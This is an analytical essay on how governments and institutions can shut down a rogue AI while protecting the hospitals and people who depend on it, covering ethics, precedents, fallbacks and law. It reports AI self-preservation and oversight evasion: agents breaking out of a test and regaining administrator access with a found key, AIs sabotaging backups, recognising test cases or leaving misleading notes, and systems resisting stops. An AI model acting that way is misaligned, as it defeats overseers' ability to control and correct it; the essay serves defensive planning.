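The best argument for giving shields less weight is that doing so could discourage their use in future. Suppose a government announces that it will shut down any rogue AI above a certain level of danger, however many people depend on it. Neither the AI nor its owner would then gain protection by signing up more hospitals, and fewer patients might end up as shields. *On the Morality of Killing Human Shields* defends discounting shields "to some degree" on the rule-utilitarian ground that officials should follow whichever general rule has the best results.

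The objection is that the government would sacrifice patients who are already shields to protect people who might become shields later. If a shutdown would kill 300 patients and save 200 other people, carrying out the threat makes sense only if it prevents enough deaths in future cases, and nobody has data on that. The patients also didn't volunteer, whereas *The Paradox of Using Human Shields in War* describes permissible shielding as involving people who have actually consented or been fairly conscripted.

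The threat may not work anyway. Dorf on Law's *Human Shields in International Humanitarian Law and in Domestic Criminal Law* (2014) discusses a proposal to let armies disregard human shields so that nobody would use them. It replies that many countries would still hold back for moral reasons or to protect their reputations, so shields would remain useful. An AI could similarly predict that a health minister would relent when faced with harm to patients. The threat also can't deter dependence that nobody planned, such as when a company sells software to hospitals without thinking about what would happen if the software went rogue.

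Foot also argues that people may refuse to give in to a tyrant who threatens to torture five people unless they torture one. If they always had to prevent the greater harm, the tyrant could make them torture someone. Her argument is a reason not to do terrible things under threat, so it gives little support to the commitment, which requires officials to do them. People who refuse the tyrant avoid hurting anyone themselves, whereas officials who defy a shielded AI have to cut off its patients.

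A more defensible commitment would be to act early, while few people depend on the system, and to give every patient full weight. Officials could still take into account that the number of people shielding a system usually grows. If they leave a rogue AI running because 50 patients need it, they may face the same decision a month later with 500. Governments can also weaken the shield by requiring fallbacks before hospitals rely on a system, which would protect patients even if it deterred no one.

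### False alarms

Officials may also close the data centre, causing five patients to die, and then find that the AI was never a threat. It would be unfair to judge their decision only by how it turned out. When Algeria joined Additional Protocol I, it declared that the information available at the time was a determining factor in judging any decision, according to a record published by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency. The same standard would excuse officials who acted on good evidence that proved wrong, but not those who could have checked and didn't.

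When an emergency shutdown would kill patients, caution is a reason to check the evidence of a catastrophe first, because the patients' deaths would be irreversible. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that states have a legal duty to guard against the risk of human extinction from AI even without scientific certainty, because the harm from delay could be irreversible. One might extend their argument to shutting down whenever a catastrophe is possible, but they are arguing for regulation, which doesn't usually kill anyone.

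The more likely a shutdown is to kill people, the more evidence officials should need before ordering it. A suspicious login could justify suspending an account for an hour, but not cutting off a hospital that has no backup. Requiring more evidence would also make it harder for someone to hurt the hospital by faking an alarm.

### What officials owe the people they harm

People harmed by a justified shutdown can still have a claim to compensation. In Foot's gas example, she expects that the dead patient's relatives would win if they sued the hospital. Under Upshur's principle of reciprocity, they would have a claim even if enough lives had been at stake to justify making the gas.

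The claim is weaker if the developer only stopped providing help it had never promised. It is stronger if people gave up alternatives because of the developer's assurances, and strongest if officials destroyed something that belonged to the patients. After a false alarm, the government should promptly pay the families of those who died, even if its officials acted reasonably, because the operation protected nobody.

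When the AI really was rogue, the developer should usually pay first, because it created the danger. This would also make dependence less useful as a shield against shutdown, since each hospital that relied on the AI without a fallback would add to what the developer might owe for patients harmed in a shutdown. But a developer facing a huge bill might hide the problem, so it should owe much more if it delayed reporting. The public should cover whatever the developer can't, since it includes the people whose lives were saved.

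Money can't help a patient who has already died, so officials also owe people a serious attempt to rescue them during the shutdown. There may not be enough nurses or generators for everyone. In a reply printed after Foot's article, the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe argued that someone who misses out on scarce help isn't wronged if it went to another person who needed it, but that everyone who needed it can complain if it went unused. By this standard, a family whose relative died for lack of a generator might have no complaint about the decision to send the last one to another ward, but they would have a strong complaint if it had been left in a warehouse.

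## Can a service keep running after the dangerous system is removed?

Stopping a rogue AI doesn't have to end the service it provides. If a fallback works, the people who depend on that service may lose only some speed or quality. Internet engineers and banking authorities have both removed a service's operator while keeping the service running.

### DNSChanger, 2011–12

The domain name system (DNS) translates website names into numerical addresses, and a setting on each computer determines which DNS server it uses. Malware called DNSChanger altered that setting so that infected computers used servers run by a criminal gang, which could then send people to sites of its choosing. US authorities alleged that the gang had infected more than four million computers in 100 countries and earned $14 million in fraudulent advertising fees, according to The Washington Times (2011).

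The victims now depended on the criminals for their internet access. If the FBI had switched off the gang's servers, infected computers would have had nowhere to look up addresses. IEEE Spectrum's *Will You Lose Your Internet Connection on the 9th of July?* reports that the original plan was to shut the servers down very quickly, which might have disconnected about four million people.

Instead, a US court allowed a non-profit, the Internet Systems Consortium (ISC), to run clean servers at the gang's numerical addresses for 120 days. Victims' computers kept sending queries to the same addresses but now got correct answers, and nobody had to change a setting. ISC's founder, Paul Vixie, installed the two new servers in New York one night in November 2011, and he describes the work in CircleID's *DNS Changer*. He could examine the gang's equipment only after the arrests, so he couldn't complete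 a detailed plan beforehand. He spent a couple of hours working out the wiring and moving a first group of victims, then a couple more moving and testing the rest. By 7 a.m. it was safe to turn off the gang's machines, which the FBI needed as evidence.

Cleaning the infected computers took much longer. Many victims had to reinstall Windows, and the malware had also changed settings on home routers that most people didn't know how to fix. Hundreds of thousands of victims still relied on the clean servers when the court order was about to expire in March 2012, so the judge extended it to 9 July.

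The servers ran for eight months. The day before they closed, about 211,000 internet addresses were still using them, including 42,000 in the United States, according to GCN (2012). Several computers can share one address, so the number of people was probably higher. The closure caused little disruption, partly because internet providers had prepared for it. Verizon, which had up to 10,000 infected customers left, sent them to a page that explained the problem and offered 30 days of free technical help. AT&T and several other providers kept redirecting their customers' requests after the deadline, as Internet News' *U.S. Internet Providers Continuing to Deliver DNS Changer DNS Services* (2012) reports.

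The clean servers preserved people's internet access but did not repair their computers. The malware could disable antivirus software and automatic updates, which left the machines easy targets, and their owners had little reason to fix them while everything seemed to work. Vixie opposed letting providers run replacement servers indefinitely, and complained that society is "much better at strategies for coping than we are at strategies for remediation". He was more open to providers cutting off infected customers in small batches, so that they would call for help. A hospital using a temporary AI could likewise put off cleaning the old system out of its network, especially if the replacement works well.

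### No-IP, 2014

Microsoft tried a similar replacement in 2014 and cut off millions of legitimate users. The company No-IP gives a fixed name to a computer whose numerical address keeps changing, so the owner can, for example, check a home security camera while travelling. Criminals also used No-IP to keep track of computers they had infected. Microsoft asked a federal court for control of 23 of No-IP's domains, planning to block the roughly 18,000 names linked to malware and let all other traffic through.

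The court agreed on 26 June, according to Krebs on Security (2014), and Microsoft took over the domains on 30 June. Its servers could not handle No-IP's usual traffic of billions of requests a day. Nearly five million names stopped working, which made 1.8 million customers' websites and devices unreachable, according to No-IP's *Details on Microsoft Takeover* (2014). Microsoft blamed a "technical error", as Dark Reading reported, and returned the domains on 2 and 3 July. Neither company could have identified everyone who depended on the service from its records. For example, one customer commented that the family had used cameras connected through No-IP to check on a frail mother who lived alone.

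Microsoft had gone to court without telling No-IP, arguing that the criminals would move elsewhere if they were warned. The digital-rights group EFF replied that this might justify secrecy towards the criminals but not towards No-IP, which could have told the judge how many innocent customers it had. In its lawsuit, Microsoft had suggested there might be none. Microsoft later accepted that No-IP had not been knowingly involved. Officials who consult a hospital before replacing a rogue AI would need a communication channel that the AI can't read.

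Microsoft's job was harder because it had to separate good requests from bad ones, while ISC could give everyone correct answers. Microsoft's plan was still reasonable, and EFF thinks it could have worked with enough server capacity. ISC moved one group of victims before the others. If Microsoft had similarly started with one domain instead of 23, it might have discovered the problem while most customers were still connected.

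### What bank resolution adds

Banking authorities do much of this preparation before any particular bank is in trouble. When a large bank fails, its customers still need to withdraw money and pay wages. The authorities can move these services to a temporary "bridge bank" until a permanent owner takes over, and wind down the rest. Customers can then keep using their accounts even if the failed bank's shareholders lose their investment.

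Keeping a service running after the dangerous system is removed requires knowing which functions are critical. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, sets out a method for banks in *Recovery and Resolution Planning for Systemically Important Financial Institutions* (2013). Authorities first ask what would happen to other people if a function suddenly stopped. They then ask whether other providers could take it over in time, and finally whether the bank is important enough in that market for its failure to do serious damage. A function that customers can replace quickly and cheaply isn't critical, however profitable it is for the bank.

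The questions about replacing a failed bank's services would apply to AI almost unchanged. Authorities should ask whether one rival could take on all the customers, whether whatever hurt the failed bank would hurt similar banks, whether the providers use common standards, and how much training staff would need. The FSB also identifies critical shared services, such as computer systems, that a bank's critical functions can't run without. In a hospital, these might include the login system and the network that carries bedside readings, and both would have to keep working after the AI is removed.

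The FSB warns that calling a function critical should not lead customers to rely on it more because they assume someone will always keep it running. It also acknowledges that preparing for an unlikely failure can cost too much. These points suggest reserving expensive fallbacks for services that people can't safely lose, and telling users of other services that they have no fallback.

A bank's functions are easier to move than an AI's, though. A deposit is essentially a record that is worth the same at another bank, and any legitimate DNS server gives the same address for a website. But a patient-monitoring service depends on the AI's judgement about which readings are dangerous, and officials can't transfer that judgement to a new operator without transferring the rogue model. They can keep the sensors, records and staff, but they need another way to make those decisions.

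### The "safe fallback" proposal

One proposal, called "safe fallback", would temporarily switch users to a weaker AI that people have better reason to trust. Regulators would require AI providers to have a tested plan for each important use of a system, so that providers could take the system offline quickly without seriously damaging the work it does. Hospitals must already have backup power for a similar reason.

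Suppose companies use a developer's newest model to watch for cyberattacks, and the developer receives credible reports that copies of the model are planning an attack together. The developer notifies its customers and immediately sends their requests to an older model, with the instructions reworded to suit it. The companies put human security experts on call to make up for the older model's weaknesses. The newest model goes back into service once engineers have found and fixed the problem. In June 2026, by contrast, Fable's users had to switch to Opus 4.8 themselves.

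The argument for making this compulsory is that a developer earns money while its model runs but would suffer only part of the harm from a catastrophe, so it may spend too little on being able to stop it. Widely available fallbacks could also make it easier for developers to slow AI development by agreement. The proposal doesn't specify what the fallback should be in each case. An institution can choose from four main options or combine them.

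| Fallback | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version of the model | Usually works with the same tools | May have the same flaw |
| Another developer's model | Can survive the loss of the first developer | May lack room for new customers |
| Simple software with fixed rules | Predictable, and can run on site | Handles only the situations its designers planned for |
| Manual work | Needs no AI | Needs enough practised staff, immediately |

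*The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026), a framework written mainly for British financial firms, sorts AI systems by how well an institution could manage without them. A system is "substitutable" if another model or supplier could replace it with acceptable effort, "degradable" if the service could continue at a lower standard with simple software or manual work, and "irreducible" if losing the AI means losing the service. An irreducible system in a critical service is the most dangerous combination, and Shelby recommends that firms redesign the service so that the system is no longer irreducible.

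When a patient can be left unmonitored for only a few minutes, the order in which fallbacks start matters as much as which ones are chosen. A bedside alarm that sounds when the heart rate crosses a fixed limit could take over at once, and nurses could begin more frequent rounds within minutes. An older AI model could follow hours later, after engineers had checked it. The alarm is much cruder than any AI, but nobody has to work out during an emergency whether it can be trusted.

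### Will the replacement have the same flaw?

An earlier version of the system is the most convenient replacement, but it is also the most likely to share the problem, because the same company probably trained it with similar data and methods. In July 2026, OpenAI had to shut down a second version from the same family of research models. An older model is usually less able to break out of its controls and has a longer record of use, but neither rules out a flaw that nobody had looked for before the incident.

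An older model that could replace the dangerous one may also be unavailable. Developers retire old models after giving customers notice, as *Beyond Training* (2026) describes for OpenAI. The notice helps customers move to the new model, but if that model is later shut down, they may have no old one to return to. A developer could keep a retired version ready for critical services without offering it to anyone else.

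Another company's model seems more independent, but models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested 15 models on true and false statements. They measured how far each pair's errors coincided, on a scale where 0 means the errors are unrelated. The share of false statements that both models accept is

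p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two models' error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each model wrongly accepts 20% of false statements and their errors are unrelated, both will accept 4%. With a correlation of 0.36, the average that Gorbett and colleagues found within a model family using one method, the figure rises to 9.8%. With 0.26, their average across families, it is still 8.2%. In their actual tests the benefit of mixing families was even less certain, because one method found slightly fewer shared errors across families than within them and another found slightly more.

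Other tests had similar results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to agree more when they are wrong, so this may get worse as models improve.

These results matter more when one model checks another than when one replaces another, because a hospital that switches suppliers and gets the same mistakes is no worse off. None of the studies tested whether two companies' models would go rogue together, or whether an attacker who had hijacked one could hijack the other. When the cause of the problem is unknown, another developer's model is therefore a better choice than an earlier version of the rogue one. Once engineers know the cause, they should test the replacement for that fault before giving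 it control of anything. Simple software is the most independent computerised option, as long as it doesn't run on machines the rogue AI can reach.

### What happens when everyone switches at once?

Even a gradual move of customers can overload a supplier. In 2026, Anthropic's chatbot Claude went down under a surge of new users, according to Tom's Guide's *Claude crashes under 'unprecedented demand'*. Some of them had left ChatGPT in protest at an OpenAI military contract. Those users moved over several days, but a shutdown could send a much larger group to one supplier within minutes.

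A switch can also overload part of a system that has enough capacity overall. When OpenAI changed its routing settings, it accidentally sent far too much of ChatGPT's web traffic to a small part of its available capacity. Some users couldn't load ChatGPT or sign in for about 40 minutes.

Suppose three suppliers each serve 100 hospitals and each have enough computing capacity for 120. If one supplier has to stop, the other two can take on only 40 of its hospitals, and 60 are left without service. But if all 100 send only their most urgent work, perhaps 40% of their usual load, the same spare capacity is enough for all of them. This is a good reason to define a minimum service in advance. Perez suggests setting it separately for each sector, such as triaging patients, authorising payments or keeping water flowing. The suppliers would also have to agree beforehand to put this work ahead of their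 ordinary customers' requests.

An earlier version has the advantage that the developer can run it on the computers the rogue model was using, unless officials have closed the data centre or the rogue AI may still be on the machines.

Suppliers can also fail at the same time. *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* (Ticong, 2026) reports that outages at ChatGPT, Claude and Grok overlapped for 93 minutes on 3 September 2026. OpenAI blamed a routing error, and Anthropic an infrastructure problem. According to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, reported an outage at its Memphis computing centre and apologised to its "impacted compute partners". Nobody has confirmed a common cause, so the timing may have been a coincidence. Even so, an institution can't assume that different suppliers' models run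 on separate computers. It should ask each supplier where its model runs, and keep at least one fallback that needs no outside supplier.

### Tools and staff that aren't ready

Switching models usually takes more than changing a name in a settings file, because the new model may require a different request format, need different instructions or lack permission to open the hospital's records. Ticong points out that software built for one supplier can't switch automatically unless someone has set this up beforehand, and suggests a simple test: removing the main model for a while to see whether employees can finish the same task without asking for new access, rewriting instructions or waiting for an engineer.

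Designers can make switching easier by keeping as much as possible outside the model. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) recommends converting every model's output into a common format before other software uses it, and keeping the rules on when to escalate or ask for authorisation in a part of the system that the customer controls. In a hospital, a rule that a doctor must be called after a certain reading would then still apply when the model was replaced. Using a common format means giving up some features that only one supplier offers.

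The replacement will also perform worse, and it helps to know by how much. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) suggests that, for each use, banks choose the best-scoring model from a provider other than the main model's and record how much lower it scores. A bank might accept a small drop for any task but require a human check if the drop is large. Test scores may not predict performance in a particular workplace, so they are better for drawing up a shortlist than for making the final choice.

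Manual work avoids these technical problems, but the people who know how to do it may have left. Shelby calls a fallback "fictional" if it exists on paper but the staff are gone or have stopped practising. In one of his examples, a firm replaces its rule-based software for checking payments with an AI and then scraps the old software, so it can't switch back. In another, a call centre can take over if a firm's customer service chatbot fails, until the firm cuts the centre's staff to save money. No one involved might see that cut as a safety decision.

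Staff need to stay in practice as well as be available in sufficient numbers, since the fall in Polish doctors' detection rates suggests that people can lose some of their skill while still in their jobs. Regular shifts without the AI would keep staff in practice and show how many of them the work needs. But if the AI is useful, patients on those shifts may get worse care. A hospital could limit this by practising on quiet days or by leaving the AI running in the background, with a supervisor watching for anything the staff miss.

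### If the rogue AI reached the backup first

An AI that resists being shut down has a reason to sabotage whatever would replace it. It might alter the older model, change the fixed limits in the alarm software or delete the patient list that nurses would need. Perez recommends keeping copies of essential records offline, where the AI can't reach them, and regularly testing that staff can restore them. The same should apply to the fallback and the passwords for switching it on, since OpenAI's agents regained administrator access in July with a key they found in leftover files.

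A copy old enough to trust may lack months of records, though. OpenAI's agents began leaving notes for one another in May 2026, but the company did not understand what was happening until July. If a hospital's AI had misbehaved over the same period, a copy of the hospital's records from June might already contain false entries, while one from April would lack three months of treatment. The hospital would probably have to restore the April copy, then add later entries after checking them against records the AI couldn't edit, such as printed charts or a laboratory's own files.

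A replacement can also inherit the rogue system's unfinished work. Perez notes that stopping a model doesn't cancel instructions it has issued or reverse changes it has made. A new model that picks up the old one's task list could finish a harmful plan even if the new model has no flaws, and the rogue AI's notes could contain instructions meant to mislead its replacement. Staff should therefore give the replacement a new task list to start from, even though this slows the handover.

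Staff might not realise they need the fallback. Shelby warns that a failing AI can keep answering on time and in the right format while its answers get worse, so equipment that only checks whether the system is running will report no fault. He suggests regularly giving the AI cases with known answers and switching to the fallback when it gets too many wrong. This should work for an AI that has drifted or broken, but a rogue AI might recognise the test cases and answer them correctly. A hospital would therefore also need people to check a sample of the AI's real decisions, which is another reason to keep staff who can do the work themselves.

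## What do current laws and emergency plans say about dependents?

Current laws give people who depend on an AI almost no protection when someone shuts it down. Several let officials order a shutdown, but they rarely cover who gets a warning, whether the service must continue, or when it may return. Perez surveyed the field and found only two proposals that would require anyone to weigh the disruption a shutdown could cause, and neither has become law.

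His survey covers forty instruments, including statutes, international agreements, technical standards and companies' own safety policies. Only seven contain a binding rule on stopping AI: the EU AI Act, two Korean acts, two sets of Chinese rules, Vietnam's AI law and California's AI Transparency Act. Of these, only the EU act, the Vietnamese law and the older Korean act provide for stopping a system while it is running. The others provide for suspending a service or ending a customer's right to use it. No instrument in force covers the servers, chips or power supply an AI runs on, and none specifies who may authorise a return to service.

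The survey includes only instruments whose main purpose is to govern AI, and probably misses some of those. This excludes older powers that a government could use instead, such as the export controls behind the June 2026 order against Fable and Mythos. Officials may therefore be able to order a shutdown without an AI law, but nobody wrote those older powers with an AI's dependents in mind.

The table compares the two American proposals with the European and Korean laws. "No rule" means that the shutdown provisions contain no rule on the point, though general law may still apply.

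| | California's SB 1047 | US AI Kill Switch Act | EU AI Act | Korea's 2020 act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Vetoed in 2024 | Introduced, not passed | In force, but high-risk duties postponed | In force |
| Who may order a stop | The developer | The Secretary of Homeland Security | The organisation using the system, its provider or a regulator | The head of any central government agency |
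| Trigger | Conditions the developer sets in advance | A "covered incident" that has already happened | Mainly a risk to health, safety or rights | Imminent harm to life or body |
| Duty to weigh harm to dependents | Yes, for critical infrastructure | Only when writing the rules | Only through the "safe state" rule | No rule |
| Who gets notice | No rule | Operators and users, where practicable | Regulators, suppliers and organisations using the system | No rule |
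| Duty to keep the service running | No rule | None, but officials must consider backups | None, and backups are optional | No rule |
| Who may appeal | No rule | The company | No special route for dependents | No rule |
| When the stop ends | No rule | No rule | No rule | No rule |

### California's vetoed bill

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed on 29 September 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down promptly. The shutdown would have had to cover the model, any training still under way and every modified version the developer controlled. Some operators of large computing clusters would have needed a similar ability.

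The bill would have required a developer carrying out a shutdown to take into account the risk that the shutdown "could cause disruptions to critical infrastructure". This is the strongest protection for dependents in any of the American texts, because it would have applied at the moment of the shutdown, but it was still weak. The developer would only have had to consider the risk, and the bill didn't specify what to do if the risk was high, such as keeping part of the service running or moving hospitals to an older model. It also covered only critical infrastructure, so it might not have helped someone who relied on an AI companion or a small clinic's software.

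The developer would also have had to state in advance when it would carry out a full shutdown. Hospitals could have used this information to plan if they had access to it.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced H.R. 9917, the AI Kill Switch Act, on 23 July 2026. Rozen's *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* (2026) notes that OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face incident days earlier. In late November, Lieu wanted Congress to pass the shutdown powers before the new Congress meets in January, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). If it doesn't, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill.

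The text before the U.S. House of Representatives applies to companies that earned at least $500 million in the previous year from an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing to develop. These companies would have to be able to stop the model from answering, cut off users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. A hospital that runs a downloaded model on its own computers would not normally meet these conditions, so it would not receive an order. Its patients would keep the service, but a rogue copy of the model there would also keep running.

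The bill's main protections for dependents are in the section on writing the rules. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have 90 days to issue the rules and would have to consider a graduated set of measures, starting with throttling. One measure is moving "an operation dependent on such technology" to a backup or an earlier version. The secretary would also have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. But the bill doesn't require the rules to include a backup, so they could oblige developers to keep an older model ready for hospitals or leave this out completely.

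The section on emergency orders is less protective. The secretary may order action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident", which doesn't mention the harm the action itself could do. A secretary could therefore defend a complete shutdown by citing the incident's seriousness, without estimating how many patients the shutdown would put at risk, though a court might interpret "proportionate" to require more. The bill doesn't list switching to a backup among the emergency actions, but the list is not exhaustive, so the secretary could probably order that too.

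A company that receives an order must, "to the extent practicable", tell operators and users about the order and how it might affect them. It must do this as soon as it can, which could still be after the model has stopped. A hospital using the model would get the notice, but its patients might not. A company that breaks this part of the bill could be fined up to $20 million a day, so it has a good reason to keep an up-to-date list of customers. The same fine would discourage a company from leaving a model on for another hour while hospitals switch over, unless the order allowed it.

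The bill's trigger is a "covered incident". One kind is unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage. Another is a "loss-of-control scenario", which requires no harm. It includes an AI that disobeys its operator in a setting related to critical infrastructure, even if the operator regains control a minute later. That is a far lower bar than the one in the *International AI Safety Report*. A brief malfunction at a water company could lead to an order that cuts off every customer of the model.

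However, the bill might not have covered the Hugging Face incident. It excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a test when they broke out. It also applies only to technology that a company sells to others, and the model behind most of the attack was unreleased. A lawyer could argue that the bill still applied because the agents had left the test environment and some ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model. The secretary could also widen some of the definitions by rule. Few outsiders depend on an unreleased model, but it could still harm many people if officials lacked the power to stop it in time.

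Only the company may appeal under the bill, so a hospital might try to sue under general administrative law instead. It would have trouble getting the evidence, because the bill exempts companies' non-public information from freedom-of-information requests. The secretary would have to report each order to Congress, but the report would not have to include the harm the order did.

Orders also have no end date. Perez proposes that emergency orders expire after a short period unless officials show again that the orders are necessary, and that everyone affected be able to seek a prompt review. The bill does require the company to preserve the model's weights, so it could restore the service once the danger passed.

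### Europe's "safe state" rule

The EU AI Act will require that the people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it "to a halt in a safe state". High-risk systems include some that help run water, gas and electricity supplies. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed this and the Act's other duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

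The Act doesn't define a safe state. On a narrow reading, a patient-monitoring system reaches a safe state as soon as it stops sending commands, while on a broader reading it does so only once a nurse or a simple alarm has taken over. The broader reading is better, because a halted monitor can endanger a patient just as a halted car can endanger other drivers. But a provider could reasonably follow the narrow reading until a regulator or court settles the question.

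The rule also covers only how providers design a system. Perez points out that no public authority can use the stop button or order a running system into a safe state. Regulators have separate powers to make a company withdraw, recall or disable a system, often after giving the company up to 15 working days to fix the problem. The European Commission can also make a developer withdraw a general-purpose model, which many other products may run on. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are not tied to the safe-state rule, so a regulator could order a model's withdrawal without first checking that every hospital using it had reached a safe state.

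The Act also requires a hospital or other organisation to suspend a high-risk system without undue delay if it has reason to think the system is dangerous even when used as instructed. It makes no exception for patients who would be in more danger without the system. The hospital must inform the supplier and the regulator, and a supplier that takes corrective action must inform the organisations using the system. The Act doesn't require anyone to tell patients that their monitoring has stopped. It mentions backup plans only as one way a supplier may make a system robust.

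### Korea, Vietnam and China

Korea gives officials the most direct power. Under a 2020 act on "intelligent informatization", the head of any central government agency may request the emergency shutdown of a system to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. A developer, provider or user who receives the request must comply unless there is "good cause" not to. A hospital could argue that danger to its patients is good cause, but the act doesn't define the phrase, and the hospital would have very little time to make its case.

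The same act lets the science minister recommend, but not require, that companies build in a shutdown function. An agency could therefore order a shutdown that the company has no quick way to carry out. Perez also doubts that a power spread across all of central government, with no dedicated organisation, could work in an emergency. Two agencies might both contact a hospital, or each might assume the other had.

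Korea's newer AI act, in force since January 2026, doesn't add a power to stop a running system in an emergency. The science minister may order a company to end a violation, but only after an investigation. Providers of "high-impact" AI must have a user protection plan. That plan could be a good place for a fallback, but the act doesn't require it to include one.

Vietnam's AI law took effect in March 2026. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system, and government agencies may order a suspension when necessary. Systems that were already running have 12 months to comply, or 18 months in healthcare, education and finance. The longer period could help institutions that can't easily replace an AI, but officials may still suspend these systems if they decide they could cause serious harm.

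China imposes the clearest duty to warn users. Its 2026 rules on AI with human-like personalities, which took effect in July, require providers to notify users before ending a service and to plan in advance how to end it safely. A rule like this would have helped Replika's users in 2023 if it also covered the removal of a single feature. But a provider that discovers a major security threat must restrict or stop the service, and the rules set no minimum notice for an emergency.

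Britain had no binding AI statute as of July 2026. Its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is about protecting essential services from cyberattacks, and a proposed amendment would add a power to deal with AI emergencies. The bill would also be a sensible place to require fallbacks, because the organisations it covers are often the ones whose customers would be hurt most by an outage.

### Who has to keep the service running?

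Other laws already require hospitals, banks and power companies to plan for emergencies. In the United States, for example, hospitals must have procedures for operating when their computer systems fail, and grid operators must have recovery plans. Perez found that none of the American rules he examined requires an institution to be able to deliver its service without AI. A hospital's plan could therefore meet the rules but rely on another AI, possibly one that runs on the same model. He proposes a legal duty to maintain a minimum service.

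The safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI cover when to delay a model's development or release, but not how to stop one that customers are already using. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. It paused some internal work and moved the model, which had no customers, into isolated test environments.

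Microsoft's general AI standard is more useful to customers. It requires developers to describe how to return to an earlier version or turn off a feature, and how long the change takes to reach every user. A hospital could compare that time with how long its patients can tolerate an outage. But even this standard doesn't require developers to build a way to stop the system.

### Who stops harmful AI in practice?

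Perez's study of past incidents is the best evidence on who stops AI systems. The incidents come from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classified them independently. Perez excluded 187 cases in which AI had only a minor role. Of the remaining incidents, 972 (about 80%) had no stop and 241 had one.

People and institutions were responsible for 209 of the 241 stops:

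| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A company's own decision | 76 |
| A government order | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| An automatic technical cut-off | 32 |

This is mildly encouraging for dependents, because a law can require an official or a company to consider patients before deciding to stop a system, while an automatic cut-off can protect them only if its designers considered them in advance.

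In 340 of the incidents where the system wasn't stopped, someone could have stopped it. In the other 632, stopping it was possible in principle, but the technology or legal authority was missing. The study classifies 506 of these as lacking legal authority, a result that depends heavily on a decision to count deepfakes and similar content as a legal problem. Where the harm was physical, 51 cases lacked the technology and only 13 lacked the authority. New legal powers alone might therefore do little to stop the kinds of AI most likely to injure someone.

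The classifications are also uncertain. The two models agreed on what had stopped a system in 80% of incidents, but they agreed on whether a stop had been feasible in only 60%. Perez settled most disagreements with rules that favoured finding a stop. If the contested cases are instead classified as having no stop, the share of incidents without a stop rises to about 86%. He also rechecked 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed, and changed the classification of five.

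The database makes stops look rarer than they are, because a stop that prevents harm seldom makes the news. The study also doesn't count withdrawals made after the harm is over. For example, a Californian shopping mall took its security robots out of service within days of one hitting a small child in 2016, but the study doesn't count this as a stop.

Only two of the 1,213 incidents involved a system that resisted being stopped. A Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer, and the chatbot Grok kept inserting political remarks despite its operators' first attempts to correct it. The study is much better evidence about ordinary AI failures than about rogue AI. It also doesn't measure how many people lost a service they needed in the 241 stops, so it can't show whether stopping too much is common.

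### What officials wanted when they rehearsed an emergency

RAND has rehearsed a much more serious case in a two-hour exercise called "Robot Insurgency". *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the exercise, in which about 50 people, roughly a third of them current or former US officials, played the president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems kills 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later the advisers learn that rogue AI agents are responsible, have spread around the world, and have begun taking over factories.

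In all four runs, participants wanted to shut down systems that the AI might have infected, but doubted the government could do it. They asked how to switch off particular systems without switching off everything, and which infrastructure to disconnect first. They expected their emergency measures to have serious social and economic effects, but didn't know how large these would be. California's power companies were in much the same position in 2019.

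Participants wanted backup systems for finance, food and health care, in case the AI had damaged the existing ones too badly to restore easily. They also wanted a plan for shutting down vulnerable infrastructure without catastrophic effects on the public. Some suggested that civilians might destroy dangerous machines themselves, but others warned that people could wreck equipment the country would need for its recovery.

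Participants regarded isolating possibly compromised data centres as a "no-regret" option, meaning it would be right whoever was behind the attack. But it could still be the wrong choice for a hospital that keeps its records in one of those data centres, especially if the AI turns out to be somewhere else.

The exercise didn't test any of these ideas. It shows what a small group thought was missing after two hours with an extreme scenario, more than a year before the Hugging Face incident. But people who knew government well had no estimate of what a shutdown would do to the public, which suggests that no such estimate was readily available in 2025.

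RAND's preparedness study from the same year contains less about continuity of service. Somani and colleagues warn that failures of advanced AI could disrupt essential services, and recommend that developers prepare rapid, flexible containment measures and practise their escalation procedures. Their main recommendations cover detecting, escalating and containing an incident, but not keeping services running during containment, so a developer could follow all of them and still cut off a hospital that had no fallback.

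Chinese authorities classify AI security incidents as emergencies, alongside natural disasters. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that a national standards committee issued an emergency response guide for generative AI services in September 2025. Treating a shutdown as a disaster could help dependents, because disaster agencies have experience delivering medicine and generators and AI regulators usually don't.

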